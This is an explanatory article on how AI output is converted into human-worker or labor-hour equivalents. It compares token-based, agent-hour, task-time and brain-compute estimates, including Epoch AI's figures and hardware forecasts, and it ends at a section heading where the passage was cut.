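# Human-equivalent workers and labor hours as measures of AI output

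## What does it mean to say that AI does the work of so many people?

Researchers and companies often express the output of artificial intelligence (AI) systems as a number of human workers or hours of human labor. Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had the hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers". In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculated that two years of chip production could support tens to hundreds of millions of AI agents. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) reported that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company ran for six times as many hours as employees worked. The 2025 estimate is based on how much text models produce, while the two later figures are based on how long agents run.

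Much of the interest in such figures comes from an argument about economic growth that Epoch AI sets out. If a shortage of labor limits growth, and AI can fully substitute for human workers, then the workforce can grow as fast as companies add chips. Companies have come close to doubling their stocks of chips in a year, which is faster than the human population can grow. The argument depends on an estimate of how much human work a given amount of computing can do, as do forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research.

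### The basic terms

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word page is about 400 tokens. Many models also write reasoning tokens while working towards an answer, so they can produce a very long text before giving a short reply.

A copy is one running session of a model. Li and Bye call a copy an "agent". Many copies of the same model can run at once, each on its own task. An agent-hour is one hour of continuous running by one copy, regardless of how much the copy gets done.

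Serial speed is how fast one copy works through steps that must be done in order, and people often give it as a multiple of human speed. Throughput is the number of tokens that all copies together produce per second or per day. Doubling the number of copies doubles throughput but does not change serial speed. A hundred copies working at a person's pace can draft a hundred separate letters in the time one person takes to draft one, but they cannot finish a chain of a hundred calculations a hundred times sooner if each calculation depends on the one before.

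### What a full-time equivalent measures

The idea of counting labor in standard workers comes from employment statistics, where the unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE). The System of National Accounts (SNA) is the international standard for measuring economies, and the UN Statistics Division's *Glossary of the 1993 SNA* defines the number of full-time equivalent jobs as "total hours worked divided by average annual hours worked in full-time jobs". If a firm has ten employees who work 40 hours a week and five who work 20, they work 500 hours in total, which divided by 40 gives 12.5 FTE.

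That calculation does not include the firm's output. If the fifteen employees get better tools and produce twice as much in the same hours, they still amount to 12.5 FTE. If the tools break down and the staff wait for a repair, the figure also stays the same, because the national accounts include "down time" in the hours that a person works. The unit measures labor input, which Statistics Finland's *Full-time equivalent* calls "work input".

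In its draft labor chapter for the 2025 edition of the accounts, the UN Statistics Division notes that adding up hours treats every hour as equal in quality, so an hour from a brain surgeon counts as much as an hour from an unskilled worker. Statisticians can correct for this by sorting workers into groups and weighting each group by its average hourly wage. The premise is that employers hire only people they expect to bring in more revenue than they cost. Without this correction, hours and FTEs are physical measures, like tonnes of goods, and comparisons are valid only where the mix of labor is similar. The Division prefers hours actually worked to FTE, which it expects statisticians to phase out gradually.

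In official statistics on research staff, one person can never count as more than one FTE, according to Statistics Poland's *Full-time equivalents (FTE)*. A copy of a model, however, can run for all 168 hours of the week, which is 4.2 times a 40-hour working week. Li and Bye use this ratio to convert 1.9 billion agents on an efficient model into the working hours of 8 billion full-time employees. The arithmetic is sound as a count of time, but time is an input, so "8 billion workers" does not measure the amount of finished work.

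### Three quantities that all go by the name of "workers"

Agent-hours are the measure closest to the official FTE. Whoever runs the copies can log when each one starts and stops, add up the hours and divide by 40. The main uncertainty is what counts as running. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a commentary on the Anthropic study, that the company's agents spend more time waiting for human input than working. If a count includes the waiting, six agent-hours contain fewer than three hours of work. Including it is not obviously wrong, because human down time counts too. But an idle employee costs a full wage, while an idle session may cost almost nothing, which gives its owner little reason to keep it busy.

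Token equivalents measure AI output as an amount of text. The calculation divides all the tokens a system produces by the number a person is assumed to get through in the same period by reading, thinking and writing. The person's figure is notional, since people do not think in tokens.

Human task time is the time that a specified kind of person would need to complete a given task to a given standard, regardless of how long the AI system takes or how much text it writes. It is the only one of the three quantities that refers to a piece of work somebody might want. Anthropic's *Economic Research* uses this measure when it plots the success rate of Claude, the company's model, against the time a person would need to do the same task alone.

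### The general formula

Most conversions from text to workers have this form:

**workers = tokens per day ÷ (tokens per human-hour × hours in a working day)**

The estimate depends almost entirely on "tokens per human-hour", the number of tokens that the calculation treats as equal to one hour of human work. An estimator can set it to the amount of text a person gets through in an hour, which gives a result in token equivalents. An estimator can also count the tokens a model uses on a task that takes people an hour, and the same formula then gives an estimate of human task time. Epoch AI did both for its 2025 figure and combined the results.

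Other estimates start from copies instead:

**workers = copies × serial speed × (weekly running hours ÷ 40) × quality factor**

The quality factor is the share of the work that is worth as much as a person's. If it is 1, the two formulas are nearly the same. Total tokens are the number of copies, times the tokens each one writes in an hour, times the hours it runs, and dividing a copy's hourly tokens by the tokens per human-hour gives its serial speed. A difference remains because people take weekends off. A copy that never stops runs for three 8-hour working days in each day but 4.2 working weeks in each week, so a weekly calculation gives 1.4 times as many workers as a daily one for the same machines.

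Some of these terms are more certain than others. A company can count its own tokens exactly, and some publish totals, but outsiders mostly have to infer them from chips or message counts. Outsiders also estimate the number of copies from hardware. The length of the working day is a convention, and weekly running hours are often assumed, usually to be the full 168. Tokens per human-hour is always a weak estimate.

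Serial speed is easy to measure as tokens per second, yet estimates often leave it out. Li and Bye say their comparison with full-time workers counts only working hours, which amounts to setting both speed and quality at 1. The token formula includes speed but doesn't show it separately, since a few fast copies and many slow ones can have the same throughput. Epoch AI acknowledges that it "glossed over" how fast the systems run.

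The quality factor is the term most often left out or simply assumed. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong about artificial general intelligence (AGI), compares a hundred million AGIs to a doubling of the US workforce, on the condition that each is as productive as a typical American worker. The comparison is sound under that condition, but it assumes the hardest part of the conversion.

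### One system, counted in several ways

An invented example shows how much these quantities can differ. A company runs 1,000 copies of a model around the clock to fix software bugs. Each copy writes 50 tokens a second, or 180,000 an hour. The example counts an hour of human work as 30,000 tokens, roughly the rate implied by Epoch AI's assumption about the speed of human thought. Each fix would take an engineer one hour, while a copy of the model uses 360,000 tokens and takes two hours. Staff spend 15 minutes checking each attempt, and the company accepts 60% of them.

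| What the company counts | Calculation for one week | "Workers" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 1,000 copies × 168 hours ÷ 40 | 4,200 |
| Token equivalents | 30.24 billion tokens ÷ (30,000 × 40) | 25,200 |
| Human task time, all attempts | 84,000 repairs × 1 hour ÷ 40 | 2,100 |
| Human task time, accepted repairs | 50,400 repairs × 1 hour ÷ 40 | 1,260 |
| Accepted repairs, minus checking time | (50,400 − 21,000 hours) ÷ 40 | 735 |

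Every line describes the same machines in the same week, yet the largest figure is 34 times the smallest. The gap between 25,200 and 2,100 comes entirely from the number of tokens counted as one human-hour. The copies write six times as fast as the notional person thinks, but they use twelve times as many tokens on a repair, so they finish repairs at half the engineer's speed. It is therefore accurate to say that the system works at six times human speed when measured by text and at half human speed when measured by repairs. Using the repair speed in the copies formula, with a quality factor of 0.6, again gives 1,000 × 0.5 × 4.2 × 0.6 = 1,260.

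Human task time does not always give the lowest figure. Epoch AI observes that GPT-5, the OpenAI model in its estimate, translates with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. Suppose the same company moves its copies to translation, and a text that would take a translator an hour takes 6,000 tokens. If every translation is usable, the week's output is 5.04 million hours of human task time, or 126,000 workers, even though the numbers of agent-hours and tokens have not changed.

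### What a conversion has to fix

The figure of 1,260 is the weekly output of 1,000 copies on program repairs, measured in the hours of an engineer who needs one hour for each repair. It counts only the repairs that the company accepts and ignores the time its staff spend on checking. Changing any of these conditions changes the figure.

The engineer is the reference worker. Someone who knows a program well may repair it in one hour, while a newcomer needs four. If the newcomer is the reference instead, the same 50,400 repairs equal the work of 5,040 workers. The same problem arises with the surgeon in the national accounts. A figure in "workers" is ambiguous unless it names the kind of worker.

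A conversion also needs a task mix, the share of the work that each task makes up. If the invented company puts half its copies on repairs and half on translation, its total is about 63,600 workers, of whom about 63,000 are translators. That total would be a poor guide to how many programmers the company could do without, and of little use to a company with nothing to translate. Epoch AI limits its estimate to tasks that AI systems can already perform, and warns that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million employees, since jobs also include other tasks.

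Readers may disagree most about the quality standard without noticing. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as they would judge a colleague's. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of the six models the institute tested in November 2026, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met its employee standard. Using 0.65 as the quality factor would be a mistake, because the score alone doesn't show how useful the work is. A report that meets two thirds of the requirements might save a colleague most of a day, or it might be useless until someone has redone it.

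The result also depends on how the calculation treats the people who choose the tasks, supply missing information, and read the output. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their work week to read everything their agents write, and that staff have turned to building tools to monitor the agents. In the invented company, the checking takes 21,000 hours a week, the full-time work of 525 people. The system does the work of 1,260 people if the count ignores those hours, or 735 if it subtracts them.

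## How many tokens equal an hour of human work?

Epoch AI calculated its October 2025 figure of 7 million digital workers by dividing OpenAI's daily token output by the number of tokens that equal one person's working day. Published values for tokens per working day differ by a factor of more than 100.

### OpenAI's daily output

One of Epoch AI's two estimates of the daily output starts from hardware. Epoch AI used press reports to put OpenAI's total computing power at about 1.1 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, and assumed that 44% of it, or about 480,000 chips, runs models rather than training them. An H100 can do roughly 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so 480,000 of them running nonstop at that rate could do about 8 × 10^25 a day. Epoch AI assumed that they reach only 5% to 30% of that, and settled on about 10^25 operations a day.

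Epoch AI then guessed that GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, to produce each token. Each parameter requires two operations, so a token takes 100 to 600 billion operations. Dividing 10^25 operations a day by that number gives 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day, which Epoch AI rounds to between 10 and 100 trillion.

The other route starts from usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and at its recent growth rate it would have reached about 4 billion by September. Epoch AI assumed an average of 4,000 tokens a message, which makes 16 trillion tokens a day. It then added a quarter for companies that build GPT-5 into their own software, bringing the total to 20 trillion. Four thousand tokens is ten pages of text, and if the true average were 1,000, the total would be 5 trillion. Epoch AI mixed the results of the two routes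 and got a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

As a check, it pointed to Google, whose models processed 980 trillion tokens a month in mid-2025, or a little over 30 trillion a day. This check is weaker than it looks, because Google's totals very likely include the tokens that models read as well as those they write, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). The paper tries a ratio of eight tokens read to one written. At that ratio, Google's models would have written fewer than 4 trillion tokens a day, about a fifth of the estimate for OpenAI.

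### From 19 trillion tokens to 7 million workers

Epoch AI based its estimate of human output on the speed of thought, reasoning that people think far more than they say or write. It put that speed at 380 words a minute, or 22,800 words an hour. That is about 30,000 tokens an hour, or 240,000 in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

Epoch AI calls this calculation "really tempting" but doesn't rely on it alone, because it treats a GPT-5 token as worth the same as a token of human thought. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models software tasks and knows how long people take to do them. Epoch AI bases its other rate on these tasks. GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that might take a programmer an hour, such as debugging a program. Eight hours of such work would take between 800,000 and 8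 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would equal the work of between 2.4 million and 24 million people.

Multiplying by eight treats the working day as eight separate one-hour tasks. A single task that takes a person all day could require more than eight times as many tokens as a one-hour task, because the model has to keep track of more. The model could also fail at it altogether.

Epoch AI combined the two approaches, using ranges for the uncertain inputs. Its median estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

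The median of 7 million workers is in effect a task-based figure. If 19 trillion tokens a day equal 7 million workers, each worker accounts for 2.7 million tokens a day, or about 340,000 an hour, which is eleven times the thinking rate and well inside the range from the software tasks. The thinking rate mainly raises the upper end of the estimate. Even if OpenAI produced 100 trillion tokens a day, the lowest task-based rate would give only 125 million workers, and reaching 300 million would require something like the thinking rate. At the lower end, 10 trillion tokens a day at 8 million per worker gives 1.25 million workers. Getting down to 400,000 requires values beyond the round numbers in Epoch AI's text.

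Figures in Epoch AI's later analysis allow a rough test of the two rates. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to around 1 million written tokens per employee per day. At 240,000 tokens per worker per day, this would have added about four full-time workers for each employee, making Meta's effective workforce five times its actual size. The task-based rates give between 0.125 and 1.25 additional workers per employee. The lower figures seem more plausible given how large companies adopt new software, although neither rate measures how much of the text was useful.

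### The rates in use

Other estimates use different rates for humans. Tom Davidson, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, used 10 tokens a second. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put a person's internal monologue at 100 tokens a minute. David Gilmore's rate of 10,000 tokens an hour equals 125 words a minute, within the normal range for speech.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, equates 500 words a second with 50 times human thinking speed. A person would then think 10 words a second, or about 48,000 tokens an hour. It also treats 230 tokens a second as around 20 times human speed, which implies about 41,000 tokens an hour.

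Epoch AI's figure of 380 words a minute appeared earlier in Jacob Steinhardt's 2023 forecast, *What will GPT-2030 look like?* Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, collected rates for several activities: 160 words a minute for speaking, 300 for reading, about 400 for listening to sped-up speech, and either 380 or about 4,200 for thinking, depending on how one counts the words.

The table converts these rates to tokens at three quarters of a word per token. The last column applies each rate to Epoch AI's 19 trillion tokens and an eight-hour day.

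| Tokens per human-hour | Words per minute | Reasoning | "Workers" at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 75 | Aschenbrenner: internal monologue | 400 million |
| 10,000 | 125 | Gilmore: equal to a slow speaking pace | 240 million |
| 12,800 | 160 | Speaking | 190 million |
| 24,000 | 300 | Reading | 100 million |
| 30,000 | 380 | Epoch AI: thinking, in condensed form | 80 million |
| 36,000 | 450 | Davidson: 10 tokens a second | 66 million |
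| 48,000 | 600 | Dean: thinking, 10 words a second | 49 million |
| 336,000 | 4,200 | Thinking, written out in full | 7 million |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 1,250 to 12,500 | Epoch AI: tokens GPT-5 uses on an hour-long software task | 24 million to 2.4 million |

Speech is easy to measure, but it is a poor basis for comparing a person with a model that writes out its reasoning. A programmer may think for an hour and then change one line of code, and the number of words they say or type in that hour has little to do with the value of the change.

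A rate based on reading speed counts tokens a person takes in, while Epoch AI's 19 trillion tokens are those that models generate. If the human rate includes reading, the machine total should include input tokens, and models process several times as many of those as they generate.

Thinking is the closest human counterpart to reasoning tokens. It is also the activity for which the measurements are worst.

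### How fast do people think?

Steinhardt took both thinking rates from a study by Korba. People often think in flashes of words rather than in sentences. The lower rate counts only the words in those flashes, and the higher rate counts the words needed to express the same thoughts in full sentences. Steinhardt chose 380 words a minute because most of the rates in the collection fall between 300 and 400. But those rates are for different activities (reading, listening and condensed thought), so their agreement doesn't make any of them the right measure of work.

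If Epoch AI had used 4,200 words a minute instead, the thinking method alone would have given 7 million workers, the same as its final median. The match is a coincidence, since Epoch AI based that median on GPT-5's performance on software tasks. Two ways of counting words in the same study change the answer by a factor of eleven, and there is a reasonable case for the higher count, because language models tend to write out their reasoning at length and a fair comparison might treat the person's reasoning the same way.

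Other experiments cast doubt on 4,200 as a speed. In *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016) asked 20 young adults to make up full sentences, some aloud and some silently, and time themselves. The silent sentences were only slightly faster, which the researchers attributed to not having to move the mouth and tongue. If people speak at 160 words a minute, full silent sentences would run at little more than 13,000 tokens an hour. The sample was small, and the researchers say that self-timed results need confirmation from physical measurements.

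*Dissociable pupil-linked arousal during overt and inner speech* provides similar evidence from three counting experiments. People who counted quickly aloud also counted quickly in their heads, and participants got further silently than aloud in only one of the experiments. Counting is not typical of office work, but it has the advantage that everyone says the same words.

These results are compatible with Korba's, because the rate of 4,200 words a minute comes from translating condensed thoughts into full sentences, not from counting words people pronounce in their heads. Psychologists disagree about what inner speech is. *Inner Speech*, a review by Ben Alderson-Day and Charles Fernyhough, contrasts two views. On one, inner speech is ordinary speech with the movements reduced, so its speed should be close to that of talking. On the other, which goes back to Lev Vygotsky, people transform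 speech as they internalize it, and its form can vary between condensed and expanded with the circumstances. If the second view is right, a person has no single rate of words per minute of thought, and a hard problem might change the rate as well as the time it takes.

Some people report very little inner speech. According to Scientific American, Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan compared 47 people with a strong inner voice and 46 with a weak one, roughly the top and bottom fifths of a larger group. Those with little inner speech did worse at remembering words and judging rhymes but switched between tasks just as well, according to Neuroscience News' *Inside the Quiet Mind*. Someone who estimated work by counting inner words would record less work from these people, even on tasks they do equally well.

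Steinhardt acknowledges that a model writing 380 words a minute is producing finished text as well as thinking, and that a person would take much longer to write some of that text, such as code or an argument with references. On the other hand, models use more words than a person would for the same work. Steinhardt also suspects that three quarters of a word per token is too high. At two tokens a word, 380 words a minute would be about 46,000 tokens an hour instead of 30,000, a larger change than the difference between Epoch AI's rate and Davidson's.

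The task-based rate is the better starting point because it connects tokens to a result that somebody can check. However, it depends on the model and the kind of task. Epoch AI combined it with the thinking rate partly because software tasks may be a poor guide to work such as translation.

### Counting brains instead of tokens

An older method divides the computing power of an AI company's chips by an estimate of the human brain's, instead of counting tokens. Epoch AI ran this calculation for comparison, assuming the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day are about 1.2 × 10^20 a second, which equals about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 workers.

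Epoch AI describes this result as "around 500× smaller than our estimate", but this is an arithmetic error, because 7 million divided by 100,000 is 70. Using the 80 million workers from the thinking-speed calculation wouldn't give 500 either, because the ratio would then be 800.

Even a factor of 70 overstates the disagreement, because the 116,000 brains run day and night, while the token method assumes a worker does eight hours a day. Counted in eight-hour days, 116,000 brains equal about 350,000 workers, which reduces the gap to a factor of about 20.

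The rest of the gap comes from how little computing GPT-5 needs to produce text. On Epoch AI's assumptions, hardware that does 10^15 operations a second can generate between 1,700 and 10,000 GPT-5 tokens a second. A person thinking at 380 words a minute produces about eight tokens a second. The brain method counts that hardware as one mind, whereas a token count at thinking speed counts it as hundreds of people thinking at once. Which estimate is more accurate depends on how much those tokens are worth, which the brain method doesn't measure.

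Nobody has measured the brain's computing power either. Researchers infer it, for instance by counting connections between nerve cells. A brain has perhaps 10^14 to 10^15 connections, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second on average. Imitating the effect of one signal might take 1 to 100 operations. Multiplying these ranges gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. By this estimate, OpenAI's chips in 2025 would match the computing power of about 1,200 to 12 million brains.

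In a 2020 review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to match the brain's performance. Carlsmith added that this would also require the right software, which could be very hard to write. A worker count based on the brain therefore describes what the chips might support with software that may not exist. Counting tokens has the advantage of starting from a model that people already use.

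### What readers take from the number

When a model works with a long document or a long history of previous steps, its chips spend more of their time fetching data from memory and produce fewer tokens. Epoch AI lists this among the limits of its 2025 estimate, which didn't model the effect directly. In 2026, it estimated that the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second from Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million a second, a fortieth as many, with 128,000 tokens of input. Long inputs are common when an agent works on a large program, so the hardware supports the fewest "workers" on some of the tasks that most resemble a real job.

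The estimate also reflects the stock of chips at one point in time, and that stock is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year.

A more basic objection is that a count of worker equivalents probably misleads more people than it helps, because most see only the headline number. Epoch AI gave an interval with its median and warned against reading the figure as a number of jobs. But it also compared its figure of 7 million with the 2.1 million staff of the world's largest employer, and a reader who remembers only that comparison will think of jobs.

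The objection is strong because headlines leave out the conversion rate, and the choice of rate can change the number of workers more than any fact about the machines. Epoch AI's 2026 analysis cites an estimate that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 440 trillion a day. At 240,000 tokens per worker per day, that equals 1.8 billion workers, roughly half the world's workforce. If only output tokens count, and they make up one token in nine, the total is about 200 million workers. At the rates from GPT-5's software tasks, the same output tokens equal 6 million to 62 million workers.

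## How many copies can run at once, and how fast?

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day is about 220 million tokens a second. That could be 22 million copies writing 10 tokens a second each, or 2.2 million copies writing 100. Both have the same throughput, but the faster copies can finish a long chain of dependent steps sooner. However, running each copy faster usually lowers total throughput.

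### Why faster copies mean fewer of them

A model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips fetch every parameter in use from memory and do about two operations with each. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which they can fetch data. When only one copy is running, the fetching takes much longer than the arithmetic, so the processors are mostly idle.

Batching uses the idle processors by fetching the parameters once and computing the next token for many copies together. But each copy also needs its own KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token in its context (the text it has read and written so far) so that the system doesn't have to reprocess all of that text to produce the next one. The chips have to read the cache again for each new token, and it has to fit in memory alongside the parameters.

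Epoch AI worked out these limits in 2026 for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips. The model's trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so reading all the parameters once takes 0.87 milliseconds. If every copy reads 8,000 tokens and writes 1,000, the time to finish a batch is roughly:

**milliseconds = the larger of (869 + 0.5 × copies) and (1.5 × copies)**

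The left-hand expression is the time spent moving data, and the right-hand one is the time spent on arithmetic. Only the larger counts, because the chips can do both at once. The formula gives these speeds:

| Copies on the rack | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, whole rack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 869 | 767 | 667,000 |
| 10,000 | 67 | 667,000 |
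| 19,000 | 35 | 667,000 |

Going from one copy to 869 multiplies total output by 580 and slows each copy by only a third. Beyond 869 copies, the limit is how fast the hardware can do arithmetic, so adding more slows the others without raising the total.

Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs and concluded that, in practice, chips achieve about 65% of their rated arithmetic and 30% of their rated bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The delay alone would keep any copy below 200 tokens a second. It also makes large batches more attractive, because all the copies in a batch share the same delay. With these corrections, the rack would produce 400,000 tokens a second, enough for about 11,000 copies at 35 tokens a second.

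That total already includes speculative decoding, which partly avoids the trade-off. A small model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks the predictions in one pass. This can triple the writing speed for a given batch size, as long as the chips have spare arithmetic capacity. It doesn't speed up reading, so total throughput rises by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

Long contexts reduce both the number of copies and their speed. With 25,000 tokens of input, the turning point in the idealized formula falls from 869 copies to 130. With 128,000 tokens, each copy's cache takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, so the rack has room for fewer than 3,000 copies, however slowly they run. According to Epoch AI, the world's 3.4 million Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could run about 570 million copies of Kimi K2.6 at 35 tokens a second each with short inputs, but only 14 million with the longest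 ones.

### Davidson's calculation for GPT-4

Early estimates left out bandwidth and started from the computers that trained the model. Tom Davidson's calculation for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, has four steps:

1. Training took about 3 × 10^25 operations over roughly four months, or 10 million seconds, so the computers could do 3 × 10^18 operations a second.
2. OpenAI had not published the model's size. Davidson inferred about 500 billion parameters from a rule of thumb that developers train on 20 tokens per parameter. At two operations per parameter, each token takes 10^12 operations.
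3. Dividing 3 × 10^18 by 10^12 gives 3 million tokens a second.
4. At 10 tokens a second, Davidson's rate for a person, that is 300,000 copies.

The estimate depends mainly on the amount of training text rather than the model's inferred size. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the finished model, because the computers also have to work out how to adjust the parameters. The computers that trained the model can therefore process about three times as much text in the same period when they run it. A larger model is slower to run, but it was also slower to train, so the size cancels out.

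Davidson applied the same reasoning to a successor with ten times the parameters and ten times the training data. Training it in the same time would require 100 times the computing power, but each token would take only ten times as much computation, so the computers could run ten times as many copies, or 3 million. Scaling up by the same factors again would give 30 million.

Leaving out bandwidth did not distort the total much. An H100 chip is rated at about 10^15 operations a second, and Dean assumes that training runs achieve 40% of that. At 10^12 operations a token, the chip would produce 400 tokens a second, while an estimate that accounts for memory limits puts GPT-4 at 256 on the same chip. The last step is weaker, because ten tokens a second is a person's speed, and the calculation doesn't show whether the computers could run 30,000 copies at 100 tokens a second instead of 300,000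 at ten.

### The five methods in *Counting AGIs*

The 2024 essay *Counting AGIs* follows Davidson in dividing a developer's computing power by the computing that one AGI needs. It does so in five ways, using human rates from about 1 to 13 tokens a second. Its results for an AGI built around 2030 are:

| Method | Main assumption | Number of AGIs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Training cost and cost per token grow in proportion | 8,000 to 5.9 million |
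| Flat cost | A token never costs more than it did with GPT-4 | 6.1 billion |
| Brain | One AGI needs 10^15 operations a second | 22 million |
| Chips | One company has 102 million H100-equivalents, each writing about 2.6 tokens a second | 20 million to 750 million |
| Quality adjustment | An AGI needs 10 to 100,000 times as many tokens as a person for the same work | 1 to 611 million |

The fixed-ratio method gives 8,000 when it uses the ratio for GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. That ratio is three times the number of training tokens, so using it amounts to assuming that an AGI in 2030 would learn from no more text than GPT-3 did. This is hard to believe, and the essay calls the fixed-ratio method the least appealing of its methods.

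The flat-cost method assumes that running each copy will always take the same amount of computing, so all additional computing goes into more copies. It starts from an estimate that OpenAI was serving about 9 million tokens a second in 2024, equal to the output of 675,000 people at the highest human rate. It then multiplies by 9,000, the expected growth in the computing used for training runs by 2030.

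The assumption that compute per token stays flat has held up fairly well. Epoch AI's guess for GPT-5 was 100 to 600 billion operations per token, below Davidson's figure for GPT-4. But newer models write long chains of reasoning tokens before they answer, so compute per task can rise even if compute per token doesn't. The quality adjustment is meant to account for this, but its range is so wide that it can change any of the other results drastically.

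The essay's estimates average 2.8 billion, or 61 million without the ten highest and ten lowest. Neither average means much, because both combine estimates from methods that contradict each other and for years ranging from 2025 into the 2030s. The methods better support the essay's concluding range of tens of thousands to hundreds of millions.

### The AI 2027 hardware forecast

Dean's supplement to AI 2027 treats the number of copies and their speed as a single decision. It measures hardware by memory bandwidth instead of operations, on the grounds that bandwidth usually limits text generation.

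In the forecast, the leading AI company has the equivalent of about 15 million H100s in late 2027 and uses 6% of them to run AI researchers. By then, AI systems have helped the company design its own chip for running models, with 200 times the bandwidth of an H100 and 17.8 terabytes of memory. That 6% amounts to 10,000 of these chips.

Dean works out two extremes for 1,000 such chips and a model with 10 trillion parameters, which takes up 5 terabytes:

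| | As many copies as possible | Very fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sharing one set of parameters | 1 | 10 |
| Copies sharing one set of parameters | 440 | 10 |
| Data read for each new token | 16 terabytes | 5.3 terabytes |
| Speed of each copy | 45 tokens a second | 1,350 tokens a second |
| Total copies | 440,000 | 1,000 |

After the parameters and a reserve, each chip has 11 terabytes of memory left, enough for 440 copies at 25 gigabytes each with 20,000 tokens of context. Bandwidth limits their speed: a chip moves 720 terabytes a second, so it can read the required 16 terabytes 45 times a second. Making the copies 30 times faster means running 440 times fewer of them, which cuts total output from 19.8 million tokens a second to 1.35 million.

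The forecast falls between these extremes, with 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in early 2027 and 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second by the last quarter. The increase comes partly from adding chips and shrinking the model to 2 trillion parameters.

Dean's summary gives a larger result than the detailed forecast, with about 1 million copies running at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second, on the same 6% of computing. The detailed figure of 430 tokens a second is about 320 words a second, or 32 times human speed on the same scale. Multiplying copies by speed gives the equivalent of 50 million people thinking nonstop in the summary and 19 million in the detailed forecast, so the summary's total is 2.6 times what the underlying calculation supports.

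Both versions depend on a chip that was hypothetical when Dean wrote, and on a model that becomes far more capable while shrinking to a fifth of its size. Dean describes the calculation as uncertain and says it doesn't fully account for the time chips spend communicating with each other. The trade-off is more reliable than either number, because it follows from dividing bandwidth by the amount of data to read.

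### Epoch AI's estimate for chips shipped through 2027

Counting only one company's chips may underestimate how many copies of its AI could run at once. If the AI could do the work of skilled staff, the company could afford to outbid other customers for computing and might run copies on most of the world's chips.

Li and Bye estimated how many agents the world's new hardware could run at once. High-bandwidth memory supply limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so they used projected memory shipments for 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 the industry could build. They then multiplied that number by how many agents each chip can run. They estimated roughly 33 million to 170 million agents for the most capable models and about 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient Chinese model.

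The number of agents per chip is the hardest input to estimate. Li and Bye's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from serving benchmarks, which measure how much traffic a system can handle. One such benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, replays real coding sessions on the hardware. It measures the largest number of agents a system can run while each still meets targets for output speed and response time.

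Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that each GB300 ran 57.5 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro in the first round of results. If Li and Bye used a similar figure, their 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million chips. The estimate for the most capable models would then allow only one to five agents per chip, so the choice of model would change the count by a factor of 11 to 58.

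The benchmark also gives a rough check on power. At 61,400 agents per megawatt, 1.9 billion agents would use 31 gigawatts, half of what Dean forecast for all the world's AI data centers at the end of 2027. The true requirement would be higher, because Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* counts only the power drawn by the chips and their memory, not cooling or other equipment. Li and Bye also note that delays in building data centers could keep some of the chips from being installed on time.

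Li and Bye convert these agents into employees in the same way as the 1.9 billion, by comparing running hours with a 40-hour week:

**33 million to 170 million agents × 168 ÷ 40 = about 140 million to 700 million employees**

The result counts only hours and doesn't adjust for speed or quality. It also assumes that every chip runs agents all week. In its 2025 estimate for OpenAI, Epoch AI assumed that 44% of the company's chips ran models and the rest did other work, such as training. Applying the same share here would reduce the range to 60–310 million employees.

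Customers would also have to want that much work. Li and Bye calculate that using only 20% of the computing to serve paying customers would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. But leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold each year. Unless prices fall a long way, many of the agents will have no work to do.

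### Why capacity for agents has grown faster than computing power

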